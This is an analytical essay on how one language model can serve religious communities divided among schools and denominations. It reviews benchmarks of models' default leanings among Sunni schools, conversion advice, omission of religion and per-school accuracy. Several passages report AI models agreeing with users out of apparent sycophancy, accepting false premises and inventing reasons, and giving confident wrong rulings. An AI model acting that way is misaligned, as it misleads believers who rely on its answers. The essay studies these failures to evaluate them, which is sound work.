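# Representing several traditions within one language model when a community is internally divided

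## What does it mean for one model to serve a divided community?

Members of the same religious or moral community often disagree. Sunni Muslims follow four schools of law, Christians differ over who should receive baptism, and every large faith has similar disputes. Members of these communities now take religious questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and usually one model answers all of them. Its developers must decide, deliberately or by neglect, whose version of a tradition the model presents. A tradition is a continuing body of belief and practice with its own texts, authorities and ways of settling disputes. A community is the people who identify with a tradition, including those who disagree about what it requires. The developers' task is called value specification, which means deciding which values a model should act on and writing them into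 its training data, instructions or rules.

Congregational prayer shows the difficulty on a small scale. The schools of Islamic law (madhhabs) differ on whether a Muslim must pray the five daily prayers with others. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026), a set of about 10,000 questions for testing models' knowledge of Islam, gives three of their rulings. The Shafi'i school considers congregational prayer a communal obligation, which is met for everyone in a place if enough people there do it. The Maliki school only recommends it, and the Hanbali school makes it an individual obligation.

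Suppose a man who could walk to the mosque prays at home instead. Under the Hanbali ruling, he has neglected a duty. Under the Maliki ruling, he has passed up some merit but done nothing wrong, and under the Shafi'i ruling, it depends on what his neighbours do. If he asks a chatbot whether he has to go, "yes" is the Hanbali answer and "no, but it is better to" is the Maliki one. The developer cannot solve this by giving the model better information, because none of the rulings is an error. Abdelaal and colleagues make the same point about marking tests, where a model that gives one school's ruling when the answer key holds another's has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense. But giving only one ruling implicitly endorses the school behind it, and models do lean towards particular schools. A Maliki who keeps getting Hanbali rulings may end up following rules that his own school does not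 endorse.

Vaguer answers can also fail to help. All the schools agree that praying together is good, but that does not tell the man whether he has to go out to do it. A list of the rulings is accurate, but it helps him little unless he knows which school he follows.

### How often people ask

The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) gives the main figures from an analysis that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in October 2026. Of about 70 million religion-related requests a week, 45% (roughly 31 million) concerned Islam, 34% (roughly 24 million) Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts total traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Religion is therefore probably well under 1% of what people use ChatGPT for,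 although the dates and units don't quite match. Even so, one company's product is answering a very large number of religious questions.

Many requests about religion concern matters on which believers disagree. About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, about 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity concerned passages of the Bible, and churches have split over how to read some of those passages.

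The shares describe the topics people ask about, so they shouldn't be read as a census of believers. Some people may be learning about a faith other than their own, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* suggests. The published percentages also cover only whole religions, so they don't show how many of the questions about Islam came from Malikis or Shia Muslims. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about the practices of modern Pagans and witches. The five named religions account for 86% of the total, which leaves nearly 10 million requests a week about something else or about religion in general.

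A count of religious requests also misses questions that don't mention religion. A Catholic and a Methodist who ask a chatbot about remarriage after divorce could expect rather different advice from their own clergy, even if neither mentions their church. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes work by researchers from four religiously affiliated American universities, who tested 27 models on 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and addiction. They also asked 1,125 American adults whether they expected answers to such questions to include religion. The researchers argue that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A model that did this would still have to choose which version of the religion to present.

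### Four kinds of disagreement

What counts as a fair answer depends a good deal on how the parties regard each other.

The four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) accept each other's rulings as valid. A Maliki scholar follows his own school on congregational prayer but doesn't consider a Hanbali a bad Muslim for following his. Al-Azhar University in Cairo commissioned an encyclopedia, 'Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, and Abdelaal and colleagues drew their questions on law from it. A model that lists the rulings with the name of each school follows the practice of the community's own reference books.

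Infant baptism is a harder case, because each side thinks the other is wrong. Catholics, Orthodox Christians and Lutherans, among others, baptise babies. Baptists hold that baptism requires the believer's own profession of faith, so they don't count a ceremony performed on a baby as baptism, and an adult convert who had one still needs to be baptised. Catholics hold that the first baptism counted and can't be repeated. A model that calls both practices valid therefore gives a third answer that neither church teaches. Reporting what each church teaches is safer, though people who are sure of the truth may not want an even-handed report either. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian network, tested seven AI platforms on religious questions and found that two of them, running Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, treated different faiths as roughly equal. It gave its top scores to DeepSeek R1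 and Perplexity, which broadly guided readers towards Christianity. That test compared Christianity with other religions, but a convinced Baptist could mark answers on baptism in the same way.

Communities also disagree about who belongs to them. Ahmadis regard themselves as Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution classes them as non-Muslims, and many Muslims agree with it. A developer who wants a model to convey what Muslims believe must first decide whether to include Ahmadis. Ethnic and national communities face the same problem. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025) describes two extreme views of Arab identity. Arab nationalists see one people with a common goal, while their opponents stress separate national identities. Some of these opponents avoid calling themselves Arabs and instead claim descent from the ancient Egyptians, Assyrians, Babylonians or Amazigh. Keleg found the split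 on Wikipedia, where the articles on Arabs in Standard and Moroccan Arabic lean towards the first view, while the Egyptian Arabic article associates Arabs with the Gulf and the Levant and leaves out Egypt and the rest of North Africa. The choice of boundary also affects how divided a community looks, because people left outside it no longer count as dissenters.

Finally, the parties may dispute who has the authority to decide. Catholics give the pope and the bishops the power to define doctrine, while Baptists recognise no outside body with that power over a congregation. So a developer who proposes to ask the church what a model should say about baptism has already taken a side in that dispute. In passages quoted by The Christian Post, OpenAI's researchers write that AI should not become an arbiter of religious truth and that "those roles belong to individuals, religious leaders, and congregations."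 A developer can follow this advice when all three agree, but it doesn't help when a bishop and a congregation disagree.

Some religious institutions would rather not decide centrally in any case. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, said in an interview for an Asia Times article that it would be difficult and unwise for so diverse a church to enforce top-down rules on AI, because local communities differ in their needs and character. He prefers principles that can guide local use. Cross was talking about how parishes use AI, not what a model should teach, but any attempt to fix one set of answers for the whole church would probably meet the same reluctance.

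Real disputes do not fit neatly into these categories, because the parties can disagree about what kind of disagreement they are having. Some Baptist churches admit members who were baptized only as infants, and so treat infant baptism as a question on which Christians may differ. Some Muslims reject following any school and want every ruling argued directly from the Quran and the hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, so they would not agree that four different rulings are equally good. A developer who sorts a dispute into one category may therefore offend some of the people involved.

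### How a model gets its positions

A model's answer on prayer or baptism can come from several stages of its making, and different people control them.

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In learning to predict what people write, the model also learns much of what they believe. Nobody picks a school of law at this stage, but the model has more text to learn from for schools whose followers have published more, and it may not keep the schools apart. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, asks in an article on Brewminate whether a model that mixes whatever is in its training set can truly communicate Islamic meaning. He thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know which acts Islam forbids, permits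 or recommends.

**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the answers the developer wants. The people who write those answers can include their own customs without noticing. Keleg's example is CIDAR, an open Arabic dataset edited by hand by speakers of several varieties of Arabic. In an accompanying multiple-choice set, the correct answers are that a man should wear a jellabiya and ghutra (a robe and headscarf) to a family gathering and that kabsa, a rice dish, should be eaten by hand. Those answers fit some Arab countries, mostly in the Gulf, but are wrong for others. Keleg chose the two items to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is, but CIDAR's creators also acknowledge that contributors' views could bias the answers.

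In **training on human preferences**, people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more like them. The results depend heavily on who those people are. PRISM is a dataset of such judgements designed to cover many cultures. By Keleg's count, only 51 of its 1,500 participants lived in the Middle East, 47 of them in Israel, and 14 participants described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab, hardly enough to represent the range of views in one Arab city.

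The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user. A mosque could use it to tell the model to answer according to the Maliki school. This doesn't change the trained model, so the mosque could switch to another school by editing a sentence.

With **document retrieval**, software searches a library for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. A seminary that adds its own catechism to the library will mostly get answers consistent with it, if the search finds the right passage and the model follows it.

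Developers and religious organisations can use the last four of these to adapt a model to one community or subgroup, which is called per-community tuning. It is hard to tell from outside which stage produced a given answer. The Gospel Coalition found wide gaps between the platforms it tested, and surmises that they come from the companies' alignment teams, who shape a model's behaviour after pretraining. It reasons that the platforms are otherwise similar in technology and training data. This explanation may be right, but it depends on ruling out other causes, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the training data. Perplexity also searches the web before it answers, so the pages it finds could account for much of its score.

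### Three approaches to a shared model

A developer can follow one party, or give each party its own tuned version of the model. Three other approaches are meant to make one model work for everybody.

The pluralist approach keeps several traditions' answers available in one system without merging them. The model might show every reasonable answer, adopt a named perspective on request, or give answers in the proportions found in a population.

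In the consensus-based approach, the model gives answers that all sides of a disagreement can accept. On congregational prayer, such an answer would be something like "it is better to pray together than alone."

The procedural approach determines the model's answers through a process that the parties regard as fair, such as a vote or a panel of scholars. The losing side then has a reason to tolerate an answer it still thinks is wrong.

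Each approach has limits. Listing the rulings suits the Sunni schools better than it suits Baptists and Catholics, and groups that disagree about who has the authority to decide may not agree on a panel either.

AI companies' efforts so far only loosely resemble these approaches. Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups at a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in 2026, whose goal, according to The Decoder, is a shared set of ethical standards. That goal is consensus-based, but it concerns the conduct of AI more than points of doctrine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) notes that religious and ethics leaders also helped with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. They were consulted, but a procedural approach would give an agreed body the power to decide. In remarks quoted by Religion News Service, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,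 suggests instead that the company should try to reflect the collective moral view of its users. Such a view may exist on some questions, but there is no average of "obligatory" and "recommended", and a model that simply gave the most common answer would always follow the largest school.

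## Which tradition does a model follow when the user names none?

People often ask a chatbot about prayer or marriage without saying which school or church they belong to. The model then answers from its default, the position it takes when the user names no tradition. Researchers can't observe this default directly, so they ask the same kind of question hundreds of times and count how often the model gives each answer.

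### Between the Sunni schools

Abdelaal and colleagues built a test of this kind into IslamicMMLU. The test has 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, each with four correct options, one for each Sunni school. The options don't include the schools' names. One question concerns a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and a guardian may only object, while under the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options it is invalid. The model has to reply with a single letter, so it can't say that the schools disagree. A model with no preference should pick each school about 25% of the time.

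The 26 models tested, all available by early 2026, differed in which tradition they chose most often. Gemini 3 Flash split its choices almost evenly among the traditions. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and the models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32–33% of the time.

The significance tests reported for these results are inconsistent. Abdelaal and colleagues used the chi-squared test. With 800 answers and four schools, a model with no preference should choose each school about 200 times. For each school, the test squares the gap between the actual count and 200, then divides by 200. It then adds the four results. The larger the total, the less plausible it is that the lean is due to chance. Running 26 tests makes a false alarm more likely, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold (the Bonferroni correction), which here means a total of about 15. They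 report that only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeds it, at 16.06.

But GPT-5.1's 35.6% Hanbali share of 800 answers is 285 answers. Even if it divided the rest equally among the other three schools, which gives the smallest possible chi-squared, the total is about 48. The Arabic models' Hanafi shares give at least 21. Opus 4.5's total of 16.06 means it can't have chosen any school more than about 31% of the time, so the only model reported as having a "significant" lean leaned less than GPT-5.1 did. The figures would be consistent if GPT-5.1 had given valid answers to fewer than about 250 of the questions, but the paper doesn't mention this. A calculation error seems more likely. If the percentages are right, GPT-5.1's Hanbali lean and the Arabic models' Hanafi lean are both too large to be chance.

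The paper also reports that more accurate models choose more evenly. The ordinary correlation between accuracy and lean is −0.38, just short of the usual cut-off of about 0.39 for 26 models. The rank correlation is stronger, at −0.53. Still, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 are both among the eight most accurate models on the whole test, so a developer can't count on the problem going away as models improve. The 26 models also come from a few companies, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes.

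Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models' Hanafi lean may come from training data from the Gulf, "where Hanafi jurisprudence predominates". But Saudi Arabia and Qatar follow the Hanbali school, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates have mainly Maliki traditions, and Oman is largely Ibadi, which is outside the four schools. The Hanafi heartlands are Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia. Gulf texts ought to push a model towards Hanbali or Maliki rulings. This is a guess, but the lean may instead come from the family law of Egypt, Syria and Jordan, which draws heavily on Hanafi law and is the subject of much legal writing in Arabic.

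### What an even split would mean

A score of 25% for each school does not show that a model treats the schools fairly, because random guessing would produce the same result. A model that consistently favors one position might also score this way. In the marriage question, three of the four options make the marriage invalid. A model that always treats a guardian as required could spread its choices over those three according to their wording, and would look fairly balanced while never giving the Hanafi answer.

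An even split over 800 questions can also leave a user with a mix of rulings from different schools. Hanafi law lets a woman contract her own marriage but requires witnesses to the contract. Maliki law requires a guardian but does not require witnesses at the contract itself, provided the couple make the marriage public. A couple who ask a chatbot about guardians and witnesses separately could get the Hanafi ruling on guardians and the Maliki ruling on witnesses. If they follow both and marry without a guardian or witnesses, neither school will recognise their marriage. Jurists call this mixing *talfiq*, and many of them forbid it.

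Equal shares may not be the right standard. The schools do treat each other as equals, but the Hanafi school has the most followers and the Hanbali school by far the fewest. Compared with each school's share of followers, GPT-5.1's Hanbali lean looks worse than it does against 25%, the Arabic models lean in roughly the right direction, and Gemini 3 Flash gives Hanbali law several times its share.

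The argument that a model should pick schools in proportion to their followers because this suits more users better supports always following the largest school. Take an invented population in which 50% of users are Hanafi, 25% Shafi'i, 20% Maliki and 5% Hanbali, and a question on which all four schools differ. A model that picks each school equally often gives 25% of users their own school's ruling on average. Picking schools in proportion to their followers raises this to 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.05², or about 36%. Always giving the Hanafi ruling raises it to 50%, but Shafi'i, Maliki and Hanbali users never get their own school's ruling.

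Neither standard helps the individual user much, because he wants his own school's ruling every time. Counting each school's share of the answers is a good way to detect an unintended lean, but developers shouldn't aim for particular shares.

### Between religions and denominations

Questions about religious conversion can also show whether a model favors one tradition. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They tested each model on all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions and denominations, counting atheists and agnostics. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 answers, 88% of its ratings were within a point of the consensus of six human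 raters.

For each religion *r*, call the average rating for joining it *J* and the average rating for leaving it *L*. The researchers' measure for a model, with *R* = 14 religions, is:

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × Σ |*J* − *L*|

A model scores zero if it encourages joining each religion exactly as much as leaving it. None of the 20 models scored zero, and Grok 4.20 was furthest from it. All 20 encouraged joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. On average, the models also favored joining the Baha'i and Sikh faiths, and leaving atheism and agnosticism. On nine of the 14 traditions, the models did not broadly lean in the same direction. Anthropic's models tended to discourage all conversion. The others tended to encourage it, which the researchers think may reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense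 of accuracy.

Some of this asymmetry comes from the arithmetic. Each answer counts once towards joining one religion and once towards leaving another, so the preferences must sum to zero. If a model rated every move a neutral 4, except that it gave 1 to becoming a Jehovah's Witness and 7 to leaving the Witnesses, each of the other 13 religions would show a preference of 6/13, nearly half a point, even though the model rated every move among them 4. Random variation also raises the asymmetry score, because the score uses absolute differences, which can't cancel out. The finding that every model shows some asymmetry is therefore weak, much weaker than the models' unanimity about Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses.

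The 14 include Catholics, Evangelical Protestants and mainline Protestants, as well as Sunni and Shia Muslims, so the researchers did ask the models about conversions within Christianity and within Islam. But apart from some sample answers, they report the results by religion, not by pair. GPT-5.4 told a Protestant drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses "do not commit quickly", an answer rated 2. It gave a Protestant drawn to Orthodoxy a reading list and advised attending the liturgy, an answer rated 5. Neither sample has a counterpart in the opposite direction, so they can't show whether models prefer one church to another. On average, models encouraged joining Islam about as much as leaving it, and there is no sample of a move between its Sunni and Shia branches. The researchers also class Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses as "minority religions" and not as Christians, although both groups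 consider themselves Christian.

Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetry "bias", because religions really differ in how much they demand and how open they are to newcomers. Their own consortium, the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), has been less careful. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* uses the word "biases", and CEFE-AI (2026) wrote "consistent bias" in slides for an interfaith forum.

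The paper has the stronger argument. Jehovah's Witnesses shun former members, and a person thinking of joining would want to know that. A fairer test would be whether a model mentions the penalty for leaving for every group that imposes one. Some answers would probably fail that test too. Grok 4.20 warned a Catholic drawn to Buddhism against "spiritual tourism", but it told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the pull "may be what Christians call grace". Both religions welcome converts, and it's hard to think of a fact about either that would justify the difference.

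### Religion or none

The most common default may be to leave religion out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on the AllFaith benchmark, a set of 150 questions about grief, marriage and similar matters. A judging model gave credit for any mention of a religious idea, practice or leader, however brief. On average, the models received credit on about 8% of questions. According to Axios, models brought up religion in 16% of answers about grief, where people expected it 59% of the time, and in 5% of answers about ethics, where people expected it 45% of the time.

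The gap between how often people expect religion to be mentioned and how often models mention it is real, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers surveyed people about 343 questions and kept the 150 on which expectations and models differed most. Most of the questions came from real chats, and a model had already filtered those to keep ones where a strong answer should include religion. Respondents were also thinking of a conversation "between two ordinary people", and might want something else from a chatbot. When asked "How old is the universe?", for example, GPT-5.4 gave a figure and the measurements behind it, and many believers would be content with that. Better evidence comes from the full set of 343 questions, where the models' mentions of religion correlated only weakly with people's expectations (0.257). Models mention religion rarely, and they also do a poor job of mentioning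 it where people expect it.

It is less clear where the omission is worst. According to the abstract and discussion, models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions than for grief, but the results section and the figures in Axios both put grief among the topics with the most mentions. The choice of questions is also slanted. Deseret News' *studies find religious bias in ai models* (2026) lists the consortium's members as one Baptist, one Latter-day Saint, one Catholic and one Jewish university. Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of the 150 questions, and no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation supplied any.

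Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) call this default "procedural secularism" in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. They mean that a model avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy and wellbeing first, and relies on the language of therapy or of moral consensus. All four authors work at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. They put 807 questions to 20 models and marked the answers twice, once against a general account of human flourishing and once against a Christian one. The average fell from 78 out of 100 on the general account to 61 on the Christian one, and from 79 to 48 on questions of faith. A typical answer on forgiveness recommended it as good for one's own healing, and lost marks under the Christian rubric because it neither mentioned Scripture nor treated forgiveness as a duty.

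This result is weaker than it looks, because answers nearly always score lower when they are graded on a requirement the model wasn't told about. A Muslim or Marxist rubric would presumably have lowered the scores too. The experiment shows that ordinary answers aren't distinctively Christian, but showing that they are secular would require grading them by a secular standard as well and comparing the scores.

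For *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) wrote 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular Western philosophy, and put them to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. After the user had pushed back once, two judging models scored the advice by the standards of the dilemma's tradition. A score of −1 means that the advice goes against the tradition, and +1 means that a wise member of the tradition would endorse it. In one condition, the model knew nothing about the user's faith. In another, a single line described the user as, for example, a practising Muslim who wants to live by that faith.

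| Tradition | Faith unstated | Faith stated in one line |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | +0.49 | +0.67 |
| Secular philosophy | +0.48 | +0.58 |
| Taoism | +0.38 | +0.64 |
| Judaism | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| Eastern Christianity | +0.09 | +0.62 |
| Protestantism | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| Roman Catholicism | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| Sunni Islam | −0.05 | +0.45 |

Rows are hard to compare because each tradition has its own dilemmas and marking guide, and the Sunni guide may simply be stricter. Comparing the two columns is safer, because the dilemmas and marking stay the same. Saying that the user is a practising Muslim adds half a point, while saying that the user is a secular seeker adds only a tenth, so the secular user loses very little by leaving this out. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average with the faith unstated, but it too scored higher on the secular dilemmas (+0.84) than on the Sunni ones (+0.23).

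Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found assumptions that they trace to secular counselling: that the user's choice is supreme, that guilt is a symptom to relieve, and that people may renegotiate their commitments. In one case, a new employee's weekly meeting clashed with Friday prayer, which, unlike the daily congregational prayer, is a duty for men in all four Sunni schools. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, explained the obligation correctly but then told him that praying alone later would be "a strategic choice". The list of assumptions is the researchers' own reading of the transcripts, and no human scored the full set of answers, but the assumptions are consistent with the numerical results.

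None of this shows which version of a religion a model prefers. The Sunni dilemmas come from a collection of hadith that all the schools read, and the Protestant ones cover only matters on which seven Protestant traditions give the same advice.

### Can any default be neutral?

Skytland and colleagues call neutrality an "impossible ideal". Kadous and colleagues similarly regard the therapeutic default as one moral tradition among others, even though it looks neutral.

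No default is neutral if neutrality means suiting every tradition equally well. In one of the FaithfulBench dilemmas, a Catholic must decide whether to consent to assisted dying for his or her father. The marking guide gives −1 to any answer that endorses it as the compassionate option, but many secular ethicists would say the father's own wishes settle the matter. No single answer can satisfy both. Laying out the options side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because it presents a rule as optional to someone who believes it is binding. Adding a line about clergy to an otherwise secular answer doesn't avoid it either. An interviewer for Sinai and Synapses complained that CEFE-AI treats religions as "special interests", and a passing mention in a list of resources does much the same.

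A low score for a tradition that nobody mentioned isn't always a fault. A model that gave Catholic advice to everyone would score well on the Catholic dilemmas but serve most of its users badly. Without information about the user, a model will give some people advice that doesn't fit them, and the default determines who they are. At present they are mostly people whose religion gives them binding rules. They can get better advice by adding one sentence about themselves, but they have to know that it would help. "I'm a Muslim" also doesn't specify which school to follow, and an Ahmadi in Pakistan may have good reasons not to tell a chatbot anything about his faith.

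A more modest kind of neutrality is to treat the parties to a particular dispute by the same rule. No default can please everyone, but that does not justify an accidental preference for Hanbali law. Models can be even-handed to a degree, and some already do better than others. Gemini 3 Flash is more even between the Sunni schools than GPT-5.1. Of the six models that Israelsen and colleagues examined most closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated religions most alike and Grok 4.20 least.

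Even when a model gives several traditions' rulings, its neutrality depends on where the developer draws the community's boundary. A model that gives all four Sunni schools' rulings on guardianship, for example, still leaves out Shia law. With an individual user, the model could often avoid the issue by asking "Do you follow a particular school?" before it answers. IslamicMMLU doesn't measure how often models ask this unprompted, because it accepted only single-letter answers.

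## How is a model tailored to one denomination or school?

A chatbot that asks which school a user follows still has to give that school's ruling. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on which the Sunni schools split evenly, whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Suppose a Maliki in Marseille learns that his uncle has died in Fez and been buried there by relatives, and he asks a chatbot whether his own mosque should hold the prayer.

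The Prophet Muhammad once performed the funeral prayer for the Najashi, an Ethiopian king who had died in his own country. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools treat this as a precedent and prescribe the prayer for someone who died elsewhere. The Maliki and Hanafi schools do not, because they regard it as a privilege of the Prophet alone. The right answer for a Maliki user is that his school does not prescribe it. A developer can try to get that answer by naming the school in the model's instructions, by giving the model Maliki books to consult, by training it further on Maliki texts, or by training it on Malikis' judgements of its answers.

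### Naming the tradition in the prompt

The simplest method is to name the school, such as Maliki, in the system prompt. This makes Maliki answers more likely but adds no knowledge of the school, so it works only if the model has already learned Maliki law.

Gloo, a church technology company, sells this method as a setting. According to Gloo's *Completions V2*, an app developer can set the "tradition" of a request to evangelical, catholic or mainline, or leave it out and get a general Christian perspective. Gloo warns that the setting is "not a guarantee of any particular doctrinal position". The labels are also too broad for some disputes. Presbyterians and Baptists can both be evangelical, for instance, but they disagree about infant baptism.

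Equip's *Admin Settings* describes finer-grained options in an app that drafts sermons, devotionals and social media posts for churches. An administrator picks a faith tradition, then a denomination, and can upload the church's own statement of doctrine. The software summarises the statement and adds the summary to every request. If the statement and the denomination's label conflict, the statement takes priority. In one of Equip's examples, a church whose statement doesn't cover how to baptise gets posts that describe baptism as "an important step of faith". Only administrators and owners can change these settings, so ordinary members have no say in what the model works from unless the church's leadership asks them.

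Atif and colleagues measured how well models answer for a named school. Their test, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on matters such as prayer, fasting and marriage. Each has an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in English and in Arabic, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The rulings come from an encyclopedia of Islamic law published in Kuwait. GPT-4o marked every answer, including its own, as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. The three best gave these percentages of fully correct answers:

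| Model and language | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 |
| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 26 | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 17 | 31 | 28 | 26 |
| Fanar, Arabic | 23 | 31 | 28 | 29 |

The Maliki score is the lowest, or joint lowest, in every row. In English, GPT-4o was plainly wrong on 23% of the Maliki questions and 10% of the Hanafi ones. In Atif and colleagues' results, Gemini's English score is also 16 points higher for Hanafi than for Maliki, although they write that Gemini doesn't share GPT-4o's disparity. They suspect that the web has more Hanafi material.

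The answer key may also be part of the reason. The researchers knew Hanafi law best and corrected several Hanafi entries, so more mistakes may remain in the answers for the other schools, and a model loses marks for contradicting them. This can't fully explain the Hanafi lead, because Fanar's English answers were graded against the same key and show no such lead. Whatever the cause, telling a model that the user is Maliki did not make it as good at Maliki law as at Hanafi law.

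A prompt can also tell the model to abstain, or say "I don't know", when it is unsure. Atif and colleagues added a warning to a tenth of the questions that the model would go to jail for a wrong answer. In Arabic, Gemini then abstained 90% of the time and gave a wrong answer about 1% of the time, but the sample had only 48 Arabic questions, so it answered about five. In English, Gemini abstained on only 20% with the same warning and was wrong on 40%, so the man in Marseille might get no answer in Arabic and a confident wrong answer in English. GPT-4o never abstained in English and was wrong on about 45%.

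Longer instructions seem to help more with general advice. In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) gave eight systems 140 personal dilemmas and, after the user had pushed back once, scored the advice by Islamic standards from −1 to +1. GPT-5.5 scored +0.28 when the user's faith was unstated, +0.73 when the prompt described him as a practising Muslim, and +0.87 with a one-page guide to being a good companion. The dilemmas come from a hadith collection that all the schools read, so these scores don't show whether a page of instructions would stop a model from mixing Maliki and Shafi'i law.

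### Adding examples to the prompt

A developer can add worked examples to the instructions, such as five questions with their Maliki answers. The examples show the model what form its answer should take, but they don't contain the ruling the man needs unless one of them covers the absent dead.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025, with and without such examples. An expert in Islamic law drew the questions from 38 legal texts of seven schools: the four Sunni schools already described, the smaller Zahiri school, and the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam. GPT-5 did best. With examples, 67.65% of its answers were correct and 21.25% contained invented material.

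GPT-5's 67.65% is an average over 13 types of task, each counted equally however many questions it has. The model answered about 553 of the 718 questions correctly, or 77%. More than a third of the questions only ask whether a certain book discusses a certain concept. Comparing positions across schools, the type of task closest to the problem of a divided community, has five questions.

The hallucination rate includes every wrong answer, whether or not the model made anything up. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to list the conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for a contract to deliver goods later. Elmahjub and colleagues marked "place of delivery" as an invention because their reference answer omits it. But the *Hidaya*, a standard Hanafi manual, lists it among Abu Hanifa's conditions for goods that are costly to carry. Some of the answers counted in the 21.25%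 may therefore be sound law missing from the answer key.

Elmahjub and colleagues say that examples improved only two of the nine models by more than one percentage point, but their table shows four: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Three others lost more than a point, and the average change was close to zero. Even GPT-5's gain of 2.23 points depends on two more correct answers among the five cross-school questions. When every question counts equally, the examples helped more, but mostly on the yes-or-no task. On that task, Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, rose from 79% to 98%, probably because it learned that the answer is usually yes. The miscount doesn't undermine the researchers' conclusion that a handful of examples can't supply rulings a model never learned.

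Elmahjub and colleagues also tested models on 51 questions with false premises. In one, a famous Hanafi book is called a major Maliki work, and the model must explain how it exemplifies Maliki methods. With examples in the prompt, five models (six according to the abstract) accepted more than 40% of the false premises, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer than 8%. If the man in Marseille asks *why* the Maliki school prescribes the prayer, a model with this weakness will invent a reason.

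### Retrieving from an approved library

Document retrieval supplies the model with passages from a chosen library. The software first turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question, then adds the closest passages to the model's input. If the library contains Maliki manuals and a user asks about funerals, the search should find the relevant section, and the model can then state the ruling and cite the page. If a scholar finds an error in a document, the developer can replace it without retraining the model.

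Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) describe an Arabic and English assistant of this kind in *Fanar-Sadiq*. Their institute in Qatar runs it as a public service, and it has handled about 1.9 million requests. A classifier sorts each question into one of nine types. Calculators handle requests for prayer times or the division of an inheritance. For questions of law, the system searches more than 50,000 documents, including the Quran, hadith, classical legal texts and modern fatwas (scholars' answers to legal questions). The model receives up to 12 of these documents by default, with instructions to rank the Quran first, then authentic hadith, then scholarly consensus, then analogy.

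That ranking could mislead the Maliki user. The search would probably find the two authentic hadiths about the Najashi, which Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists use as evidence for the prayer. Maliki jurists read the same hadiths as describing a privilege of the Prophet. A system that ranks hadith above a school's manuals may tell the man to hold the prayer and support this with an accurate citation.

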